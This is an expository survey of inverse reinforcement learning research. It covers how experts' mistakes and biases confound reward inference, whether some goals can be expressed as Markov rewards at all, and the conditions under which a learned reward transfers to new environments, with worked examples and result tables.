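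The learner may never identify the reward. If an adversary keeps setting the same task, the learner gets no new information after the first demonstration, but it can repeat what the person did. An unfamiliar task may cause a mistake, which gives the learner new information. The bound on mistakes covers changes in the dynamics as well as in the task's reward, so it limits how often transfer can fail even if the first demonstration doesn't identify the reward.

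If the person provides single recorded runs instead of full demonstrations, each run has to start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a fresh run might never reach that state. The learner also has to average over several corrections before it rules out any reward functions, and the upper bound on its mistakes grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

This protection depends on someone checking each policy or action and noticing when it is poor. The bound is also on the number of mistakes, whatever their severity, so a badly parked car and a crash each count as one.

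## Experts who err and goals that no reward function expresses (2015–2024)

Corrections help a learner only if the person giving them is right. People often make mistakes, many of them systematic. From 2015, this worried researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

These researchers wanted learned rewards to do more than copy drivers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, list the usual reasons for preferring a reward function to a copied policy: the agent may have to outperform people, act in new environments or be interpretable. A machine that helps to run a company or plan a city will face situations where nobody has shown it what to do. If its reward function captured what people want, it could still work out a good action, perhaps a better one than its teachers would have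 chosen.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

*Model Misspecification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes how inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can go wrong. Suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. A behavioral clone would repeat the wasted walk. An IRL learner that assumes the person knew the opening hours would infer that the person wanted a walk, and might then suggest walks in a city where the cafés are open.

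Steinhardt and Evans's main example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last day. If the paper is worth the effort, a fully rational person writes it on the first day, because waiting slightly lowers the reward. They ran an IRL learner that assumed Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After observing her relax for six days, the learner assigned a very high probability to her caring less about the paper than about avoiding the work. When she finally wrote it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of the paper's value returned to roughly its initial level.

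A second learner also considered that Alice might discount the future hyperbolically. For example, she might divide the value of a reward t days away by 1 + 0.2t. She then prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, since they are worth 15.3 and 14.3 to her today. But when the $100 is available immediately, the $110 a day later is worth only 91.7, so she takes the $100. No fixed discount factor produces this reversal. The second learner never became confident that Alice didn't care about the paper.

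A clone does better here than the first IRL learner. It would put off the work, as Alice did, but it would finish the paper. A system that acted on the first learner's estimate after six days would abandon the paper.

In another example, someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong idea of the plan may score lower, so choosing the more accurate model can mean choosing the wrong reward. If a short cut to the goal appears, a system with the correct reward would take it, but a system that has the wrong reward or clones the person's behaviour would carry on with the boring work.

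### The model of mistakes

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano asked what would remain difficult with unlimited data and computing power. He imagined having a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and using this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open, even though the table would solve imitation completely.

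Predictive accuracy is no longer a useful guide, because a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, the learner needs a model of how people err, so that it can tell which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano doubted that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He accepted that simple models of error work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city.

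Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both predict his behaviour well across many hypothetical situations. More observations would not show which theory is right, whereas observing a perfectly modelled expert in enough different environments can identify the reward.

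### Every reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann turned this worry into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which can be any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A learner given the policy π must find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

For every policy π and every reward function, some planner outputs π when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Observing a person's behavior therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the learner assumes something about the planner.

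Machine learning researchers often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, but here that makes matters worse. These are five explanations of the driver who takes the bridge on the road map from the earlier sections. The last column gives the true reward that a competent planner would earn with each reward function after the bridge closes:

| Planner | Reward function | True reward, bridge closed |
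|---|---|---|
| Finds the best route | −1 per step, 10 at the goal | 6 |
| Ignores the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything from −10 to 6 |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does | −10 |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does | 6 |
| Finds the worst route | 1 per step, −10 at the goal | −10 |

(The fourth reward leads to the detour only by luck, because ten attempts at the closed road would collect the penalty ten times.)

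Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy, so no planner-reward pair can be much shorter than the policy. The second, third and fourth explanations add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. The fifth is the first with two signs reversed, so it is about as short as the first.

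They further argue that a reasonable explanation of a real person is longer than these, because it has to specify details such as how strongly an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. This claim is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational. The rest of the argument also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation has the shortest code.

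The result qualifies the claim that rewards are succinct. Two numbers may be enough to specify a driver's goal, but describing a fallible person requires both the goal and all of the person's biases, which together may be no shorter than the policy.

A learner that can't find the reward also can't fall back on a policy that is safe under all possible rewards. If R is the reward with the largest gap between its best and worst policies, any policy's shortfall under R and its shortfall under −R add up to that gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from 2017 work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

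Armstrong and Mindermann do not consider the problem hopeless, because people routinely judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree. To do so, people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, and the learner needs some of these "normative assumptions" too. A cloned policy needs none, because it never has to separate the person's goal from their mistakes. It is therefore the safer choice when matching the person is enough, but it can't help when the aim is to do better.

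### Which errors in the expert model are harmless

Inverse reinforcement learning can tolerate some error in its assumption about the expert. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out how far a real expert can differ from the assumed one before the learned reward has the wrong optimal policies in the source environment. They also applied a stricter test, in which the learned reward must rank all policies as the true reward does.

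They compared three assumptions about the expert. The expert may be optimal, soft-optimal as in maximum-entropy IRL, or "Boltzmann-rational", which means choosing with the same formula as the soft-optimal expert but valuing each action as if every later choice will be optimal.

| Assumed expert | Harmless errors: same optimal policies | Harmless errors: same ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
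| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the real expert takes the best actions most often in every state | A wrong noise level |
| Soft-optimal | No simple description | A wrong noise level |

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. If a driver has noise level σ = 2 and the bridge route is worth 2 more than the detour, the driver takes the bridge 73% of the time. A learner that assumes σ = 1 infers a difference of 1 and still plans to take the bridge.

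The condition for the Boltzmann-rational model allows for many random mistakes but not for systematic ones. Alice violates it because she takes the worse action on each of the first eight days. The condition can also fail when the learner mistakes one standard model for another. Suppose the left fork leads to one route worth 10 and the right fork to a junction with three routes worth 9.5 each. A soft-optimal driver with σ = 1 values the right fork at 9.5 + log 3 ≈ 10.6 and takes it 65% of the time. A learner that assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational wrongly concludes that the right fork leads to the better route.

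None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In the earlier choice between a reward of 4 now and 10 in four steps, an expert with γ = 0.5 takes the 4. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 then infers that the later reward is at most 4/0.9⁴ ≈ 6.1, when it is actually 10. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

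These results require exact agreement between the learned and true rewards, so a tiny error in γ counts as a failure even if it would do almost no harm. But Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the errors in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and concluded that very mild mistakes in the expert model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

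### Learning the biases from data

If researchers can't specify how people err, a learner might infer it from examples. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate the expert's planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. To infer the reward once the network predicts the expert well, the learner can adjust the reward until the network's policy matches the observed one.

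Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a learner cannot infer both an expert's reward function and the expert's way of planning from behavior without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that the expert plans in the same way on similar maps, and tried two additions. In one version, the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, it was given none, but its network started as a nearly optimal planner and then adapted to the expert.

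The experts were simulated, on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded cells. Some discounted hyperbolically, looked only a short way ahead, or misjudged how often a move would go wrong. Each also had a noisy version. The scores give the true reward from planning optimally with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Expert | Network, assumes optimal | Network, assumes noisy | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, starts near-optimal | Exact planner, assumes optimal |
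|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Hyperbolic | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Noisy hyperbolic | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

(The hyperbolic expert here does not foresee its own changes of mind.)

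When all the learners used the network, learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy as a planner hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. That conclusion holds only for the experts without noise, for whom an exact planner did very well even though it wrongly assumed they were optimal. The exact planner's average across the tests is well below that of the learned planners. In these tests, a wrong assumption about noise hurt performance more than a wrong assumption about bias.

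Shah and colleagues also measured how well each learner predicted the expert's actions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal expert, the most accurate learner was a network that had started from scratch, with no push towards optimality. It predicted 72.4% of the actions, which made it the best choice for imitation alone, but planning with its inferred reward earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact planner predicted 25.7% of the actions and earned 98.1%. Accuracy is low partly because several actions are often equally good.

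A person's biases can also help the learner infer rewards, if the learner knows what the biases are. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so the learner can infer nothing about the rewards from that choice. An optimist risks the hole to get the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one is larger.

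### Letting the person teach

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, questioned the assumption that a person should demonstrate a task by doing it as efficiently as possible. They described learning as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of possible rewards and narrows it down by watching the person. It aims to serve the person's reward without adopting it as its own, so if it learns that people want coffee in the morning, it makes them coffee but does not want any itself.

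In their example, the person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot, working alone, makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49. The best demonstration on its own is two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9, but 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person makes one of each instead, the demonstration is worth 0.02 less, but the robot can learn to make 50 of each, which is worth 4.1 more.

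Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each item followed by 50 more of each is worth 51. The mixed demonstration is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). If the robot expects the person to choose this way, it can infer from a demonstration that looks like a mistake that the person values the two items about equally.

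Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid, with 500 random reward functions and a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL. A simulated expert that maximised its own reward tended to go straight to the best spot and stay there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teacher visited other rewarding areas too. After learning from the teacher, the robot planned better from random starting places, although its algorithm still assumed an ordinary expert. A robot that only copied the teacher's actions would have done worse than one that copied the expert's, because the teacher's tour was useful only as information about the reward.

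This approach handles demonstrations that are deliberately inefficient, but not real mistakes, because the original game assumes a rational person. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed that assumption and found a much faster way to solve the game. The robot still needs some model of how the person's actions depend on the reward, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to that model too.

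### A written reward as evidence

People also make mistakes when they write a reward function by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, also called Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later drives into lava, which her reward function does not cover.

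Their solution is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants in the places she had in mind. They assume that she is more likely to write a given reward function the better the robot would behave, by her true reward, when following it on the training maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned on the training maps)

Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The training maps had no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot should consider both possible.

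An approximate version plans with the written reward on the training maps, treats the result as β expert demonstrations, and runs IRL on them. A reward function written for one environment thus carries roughly the same information as a demonstration there, which reverses the usual argument for rewards.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose lava covers the bridge on the road map, and the robot thinks crossing it could add −10, 0 or 10 to the route's usual value of 8, with equal probability. The average is still 8, and the detour is worth 6, so a robot that maximises the average crosses. A robot in the paperclip game would do the same, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that its best policy, once it works alone, is to plan with its average estimate of the reward. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because crossing could be worth −2.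 *Inverse Reward Design* therefore combines the inference with risk-averse planning. This can make the robot too cautious. If the unfamiliar surface were fresh tarmac, the robot would lose 2 by avoiding it.

In the grid experiments, robots that optimized the written reward as given went through the lava, while robots using the new method avoided it. The new method also avoided lava when the robot had no feature for it and had to detect unfamiliar terrain from raw sensor readings. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but now some cells looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot using the new method went to a target on which both sensors agreed. These experiments used small simulated worlds and a simulated designer. A copied policy would also have no guidance on lava, and ordinary cloning has no mechanism for making it cautious.

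### Tasks that no reward captures

All of these methods assume that some reward function describes what the person wants. This is a version of the "reward hypothesis", the claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the hypothesis to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The signal is usually a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

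*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel and colleagues, proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses one of that paper's smallest examples, which has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions. Two policies both choose the second action in s₀ and differ only in s₁. Neither ever reaches s₁, so they collect the same rewards, and no reward function can rank one above the other.

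That case is not very troubling, because the two policies never behave differently. A driving rule gives a more practical one. A driver passes two sets of roadworks, each on the left or the right, and must keep to the same side at both. Let a and b be the rewards for left and right at the first, and c and d those at the second:

| Choices | Total reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | a + c | Yes |
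| Right, right | b + d | Yes |
| Left, right | a + d | No |
| Right, left | b + c | No |

The totals for the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no values of a, b, c and d make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones.

A copied policy has the same problem if it also ignores the past. An expert who goes left twice on half the runs and right twice on the rest seems to pick a side at random at each set of roadworks. The clone then changes sides on half of its runs. Adding the first choice to the state solves the problem for both learners, and a reward of 1 for matching the earlier side is then enough.

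A designer could also settle for a reward that makes only one acceptable policy optimal, such as 1 for each time the driver passes on the left. This works until the left side of the second roadworks closes. The best plan under this reward is then to pass the first roadworks on the left and the second on the right, which breaks the rule. A clone that always goes left fails at the second roadworks. Only a learner that uses the actual rule goes right both times.

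Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that check whether a reward can capture a task and, if so, construct one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the roadworks, one reward could count left turns at the first set minus left turns at the second, and another could count the reverse. A policy is acceptable if neither total is negative.

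### When a single reward is enough

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives conditions under which a reward function does suffice. Four of them come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness: for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
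- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A fifth condition is that adding the same first step before two futures must not change which is better, and must shrink the difference in their value by the discount factor. The roadworks rule violates this condition because the better side at the second set of roadworks depends on the side chosen at the first.

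*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concentrates on goals that a single reward cannot express. For example, someone may want to avoid any extra risk to pedestrians, however much time taking it would save. This preference violates the continuity axiom. If a minute saved is worth 1 and an injury −1,000,000, a one-in-ten-million risk of injury lowers the expected reward by only 0.1, so the agent accepts it to save a minute. With a larger penalty, the agent still accepts a small enough risk. A policy can express the goal directly by comparing risks first and using time only to break ties. This is an advantage when someone writes the rule down, but cloning recovers the rule only where the recordings show it. Real drivers may not have such a goal, since they accept some risk whenever they set out.

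Incomparable options violate completeness. A person choosing between two careers may find neither better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus for one would settle the choice, but many people would still hesitate. An IRL learner that sees each career chosen half the time gives them equal value, and with σ = 1 it predicts that adding a bonus worth 1 to one career will raise its share of choices to 73%. A clone is more faithful to the old choices but has no basis for responding to the bonus.

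In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that utility maximisation describes people poorly, that rational agents need not maximise utility, and that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values. They would align an AI system with standards for its social role, such as that of an assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. Copying people would not meet this aim either, since people often fall short of the standards they endorse. But some standards, such as a duty to keep a client's secrets, restrict actions directly, which makes them more like part of a policy than a score for outcomes.

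## What it takes for a learned reward to transfer (2021–2026)

A reward learned in one environment can fail in another, as it does when the bridge closes, even if a single reward function describes the expert's goal and the learner knows how the expert chooses. From 2021, researchers tried to state the conditions under which a learned reward will transfer: what the learner must assume about the reward, how different the source environments must be, and how many demonstrations the learner needs.

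### The rewards that fit

In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (2021), Alberto Maria Metelli and colleagues characterised the whole set of rewards that make an expert optimal. Researchers now call it the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, write it out explicitly. If the expert always takes the best action, every reward in the set has the form

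r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − c(s,a)

The values V(s) can be any numbers. The penalty c(s,a) is the amount the expert would lose by taking action a in state s. It is zero for the expert's action and can be any non-negative number for the others.

On the road map, the true value is 8 at S, 9 at the bridge B and 7 at the first point of the detour. The formula gives 8 − 9 = −1 for taking the bridge road and 8 − 7 − 2 = −1 for starting on the detour, where 2 is what the driver loses by going that way. If we replaced the 7 with 100, or the 2 with 50, the resulting reward would still explain the driver's route.

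With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 100 free values and 300 penalties that only have to be non-negative. If the expert is soft-optimal, only the 100 values are free.

The learner still has to choose one policy. Many methods use whichever fitting reward the algorithm happens to find. A cautious learner could instead minimise its largest shortfall from the highest possible total under any fitting reward, but this requires a limit on the size of the rewards and is generally hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average shortfall, which only requires finding the best policy for the average reward. This works because the highest possible total under each reward doesn't depend on the learner's policy, and a policy's own total is a weighted sum of the rewards.

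The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstration. They instead limit the values and penalties, so that every policy the expert might follow gets equal weight. Positive and negative values of V then cancel out in the average. For an optimal expert, the average reward (after rescaling) is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other action in the states the expert visited. For a soft-optimal expert, it is log π(a|s), the reward that Rawat and Rust gave as their extreme case.

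So a learner that averages over all the rewards that fit the expert's behavior tends to repeat the expert's old actions. Lazzati and Metelli saw this on a 10-by-10 grid where the target environment reversed the controls, so that "right" moved the agent left. In the squares the expert had visited, their learner tried to replay the expert's actions. If the expert had been heading for something on the right, those actions would now lead away from it.

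Lazzati and Metelli defend the average as a reasonable choice for a learner with no information beyond the demonstrations. Most designers know more, and one who knows that no place on the map is worth 100 would not give V and −V equal weight. Still, the result shows that a reward learner can expect to beat a clone only if it assumes something about the reward or sees the expert act somewhere else.

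### Two environments that are almost the same

Observing the expert in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward up to a constant, but the theorems that show this assume the learner knows the expert's exact policy in both. Real learners have a limited number of recordings of the expert, so they can only find a reward that nearly fits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well such a reward transfers.

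A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each one, the best policy for the learned reward earns a total true reward within ε of the maximum possible. These totals include a bonus for random choices, as they do for a soft-optimal expert. Exact transfer, where ε = 0, is unrealistic with limited data.

One of their examples, with two states (0 and 1) and two actions, shows how a near fit can go wrong. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, but the learner gives state 1 a reward of −1.

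- In the first source environment, both actions lead to state 0 with a probability of 75%. The expert's choices make no difference, so a soft-optimal expert chooses at random, whichever reward is correct.
- In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it by β. If β is small, the expert's choices are still almost random, and the reversed reward fits them almost perfectly.

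These two environments pass the rank test of Rolland and colleagues for any β above zero, so they would identify the reward if the policies were known exactly. But in a third environment, where the agent's actions do control where it goes, a learner with the reversed reward falls 4.81 short. For comparison, an agent that spent all its time in state 1 would collect a reward of 10.

### Principal angles

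A yes-or-no test can't distinguish a useful second environment from a useless one, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measured how much the undetectable changes to the reward differ between the two environments. A reward can be represented as a point in space, with one coordinate for each state–action pair. The shaping terms that can be added to the reward without changing the expert's behaviour in one environment form a flat surface through the origin, such as a line or a plane. Observing the expert there shows only which parallel copy of that surface contains the true reward. Observing the expert in a second environment places the reward on a second surface, so the true reward must lie where the two meet.

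With limited data, each surface becomes a slab. The learned reward could be anywhere in the region where two slabs overlap, which is small if they cross at right angles and long if they are nearly parallel.

Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to higher-dimensional subspaces. The smallest is always zero here, because a constant added to all the rewards is hidden in every environment. If the second smallest is also zero, the environments share another hidden direction and the rank test fails. In the two-state example, the second smallest angle is about 4° for β = 0.1 and 36° for β = 0.75, its largest value.

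Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the learned reward is then ε-transferable to any dynamics on the same states and actions, with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

Here θ is the second principal angle, and ε̂ is the larger of the two experts' shortfalls from optimal under the learned reward, so a smaller ε̂ means the reward fits better. The constants η and σ depend on the form of the expert's randomness, the environments and the permitted rewards. With these held fixed, raising the angle from 4° to 36° in the example makes the bound about 85 times smaller.

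Experiments tested the idea on a grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent an extra square. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind, and the learner then planned for a south wind or for swapped controls. Stronger wind made the two source environments more different. As this difference grew, the learned reward came closer to the true one and transferred better to both targets.

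### Why guarantees are possible at all

Skalse and Abate proved that demonstrations from one environment can't guarantee transfer, even to very similar dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour nevertheless have a guarantee for a single source environment. If θ is now the largest principal angle between source and target, the loss is at most

(2/η) × max(2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ)

D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the learner considers possible. Small changes in the dynamics give small angles, so the loss is small.

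The results are compatible because they make different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow arbitrarily large rewards, so a driver's preference for a village over a farm could be worth 1,000 without showing up in the demonstrations. In the formula above, that would make D enormous. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards, which depend on the state and action but not the next state. They also require an expert who takes every action with nonzero probability and a process that visits every state, and they accept an error of ε. With one expert and no restriction on the form of the reward, exact transfer to every nearby environment is still impossible.

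The assumption about the expert is the hardest of these to drop. An expert who always takes the best action shows only that this action is at least as good as the alternatives, not how much better it is. A good fit therefore no longer means that the learned reward is close to the true one, even after allowing for shaping. The guarantee also weakens gradually as the expert becomes less random.

The worst-case constants are too large for practical use. With 4 actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a noise level of 1, two factors in the bound for two soft-optimal experts multiply to about 8 × 10¹⁵. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large. The angle is more useful for comparing possible source environments than for predicting an actual loss.

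### Estimating the reward with the target in mind

A learner usually estimates the reward from the source data, freezes it and then plans in the target environment. Any error in that estimate becomes an error in the target's rewards. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hao, van der Laan and colleagues instead solve the equations for the source reward and the target values together.

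The advantage arises because the joint solution corrects for leftover error in the source equations. It adjusts the target equations by the amount that error would have contributed, which cancels the error to first order. A leftover error of 1% then has roughly the same effect as one of 0.01%. The correction doesn't help with errors in the estimated source dynamics, and the joint problem is larger, so Hao and colleagues don't claim better results on every dataset.

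They tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. The target differed from the source in its clinical dynamics, its discount factor and the amount of randomness in the policy. The learner had 2,500 expert episodes from the source and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the target. These are the average results for the least random target policy:

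| Measure | Separate estimation | Joint estimation | Separate, with a joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in target state values | 83.38 | 6.74 | 6.42 |
| Squared error in source reward | 5.63 | 4.76 | 18.62 |
| Loss from following the learned policy | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

Joint estimation reduced the error in the state values by 92% but the loss by only about 2%. All three methods chose nearly the same treatments, so the joint method mainly improved the forecast of how much reward those treatments would earn. That could matter to a hospital deciding whether to use a policy at all. The last column shows that the method with the least accurate reward tied for the best policy, so the accuracy of a reward can be a misleading measure of how well it transfers.

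All three methods fixed the reward for giving no treatment, as economists often do for one action, which helped in choosing a reward from the feasible set. Hao and colleagues study what happens after someone has chosen such a convention, not whether it is correct.

### Choosing where the expert acts

If a second environment helps, a designer may be able to choose a good one. Moving an obstacle in a laboratory is often cheaper than paying an expert for another hundred demonstrations. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration.

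The learner keeps a collection of rewards that could be correct. For each available environment, it finds the policy with the lowest average shortfall under these rewards. It then selects the environment for its next demonstration by choosing the one where the policy it found there has the largest average shortfall, because uncertainty about the reward does the most harm in that environment.

Suppose the learner considers two rewards for the road map equally likely: the true reward, and one that gives 4 for taking the bridge road because it stores a potential of 5 at the bridge by action. On the open map, the bridge route is best under both rewards, so there is no shortfall and nothing to learn. On the closed map, the true reward favours the detour, while the other favours ten failed attempts to take the bridge road, and every plan has an average shortfall of at least 8. The learner therefore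 asks to see the driver on the closed map.

The first experiment used a maze with three goals and some squares of lava. The learner could move the walls, and it saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and most of the lava. With a fixed maze, it found only the goal nearest the start, however often the expert repeated the task. With random mazes, it also missed some goals, and some of those mazes had no route to a goal.

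For simulated robots, Kleine Buening and colleagues extended adversarial IRL to several environments. The learner trains one state reward for all the environments and a separate potential function for each. The potential functions can then absorb whatever shaping is specific to each environment. The learner chose among 20 source environments, which differed in their walls or in gravity and the robots' bodies, and saw 50 demonstrations in total. These are the average scores in 10 other environments, where 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is that of a random policy:

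| Method | Maze | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| RIME | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 |
| Clone, one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

(RIME, a 2022 method by Jongseong Chae and colleagues, uses demonstrations from several environments to train a single policy that should work in all of them.)

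For the hopper and the half-cheetah, random environments did at least as well as chosen ones, so most of the benefit came from variety. More demonstrations did not make up for a lack of variety in the maze, where adding them did not significantly improve adversarial IRL with one environment.

The swimmer is a clear counterexample to the claim that rewards transfer better. Its cloned policy outperformed the policies trained on every learned reward, apparently because the expert's movements still worked well after the changes to gravity and the body. A clone on the slow bridge does well for the same reason. In the other tests the reward learners had an advantage, because each learned reward was used to train a new policy in every test environment, while the cloned policies were not retrained.

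### Asking where there is most to learn

Kleine Buening and colleagues gave no guarantee of how many demonstrations their method needs. The method also takes a lot of computation, because judging each environment requires planning for many candidate rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes less computation and has such a guarantee.

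Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is soft-optimal with a known noise level. They measure the information an environment provides by how much the expert's behaviour there would change if the reward weights changed in a given direction. Some changes, such as adding a shaping term or a reward in an unreachable state, would have no effect on behaviour, so no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal those parts of the reward.

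The algorithm has two phases:

1. Warm up by asking for demonstrations in each available environment in turn. When the warm-up ends, fit a reward to all the data.
2. Use the current reward to estimate how much information each environment would provide in every direction, compared with the information already collected there. Ask for the next demonstration where this ratio reaches its highest value, refit the reward and repeat.

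For example, suppose the learner has collected 50 units of information about one direction and 2 about another. Environment A would add 5 units in the first direction, and environment B would add 1 unit in the second. The ratios are 5/50 = 0.1 and 1/2 = 0.5, so the learner chooses B although A offers more information in total. (In the experiments, Villin and colleagues used a related score that combines all the directions.)

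The warm-up is necessary for the proof because the information depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. A poor early estimate could lead the learner to choose the wrong environments.

### The error that data can't remove

After the warm-up, the bound on the loss in each available environment shrinks in proportion to 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the total number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many reward directions the environments can together reveal, but not on the number of environments. This guarantee does not hold for a learner that keeps taking turns among the environments. If only one environment in a hundred is informative, that learner spends 99% of its demonstrations on the others.

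For an environment P outside the available set, the bound has two parts:

loss in P ≤ (a part that shrinks like 1/N) + constant × h(P) × B²

B limits the size of the reward weights, and h(P) measures how strongly behaviour in P depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal. If there are no such parts, h(P) is zero.

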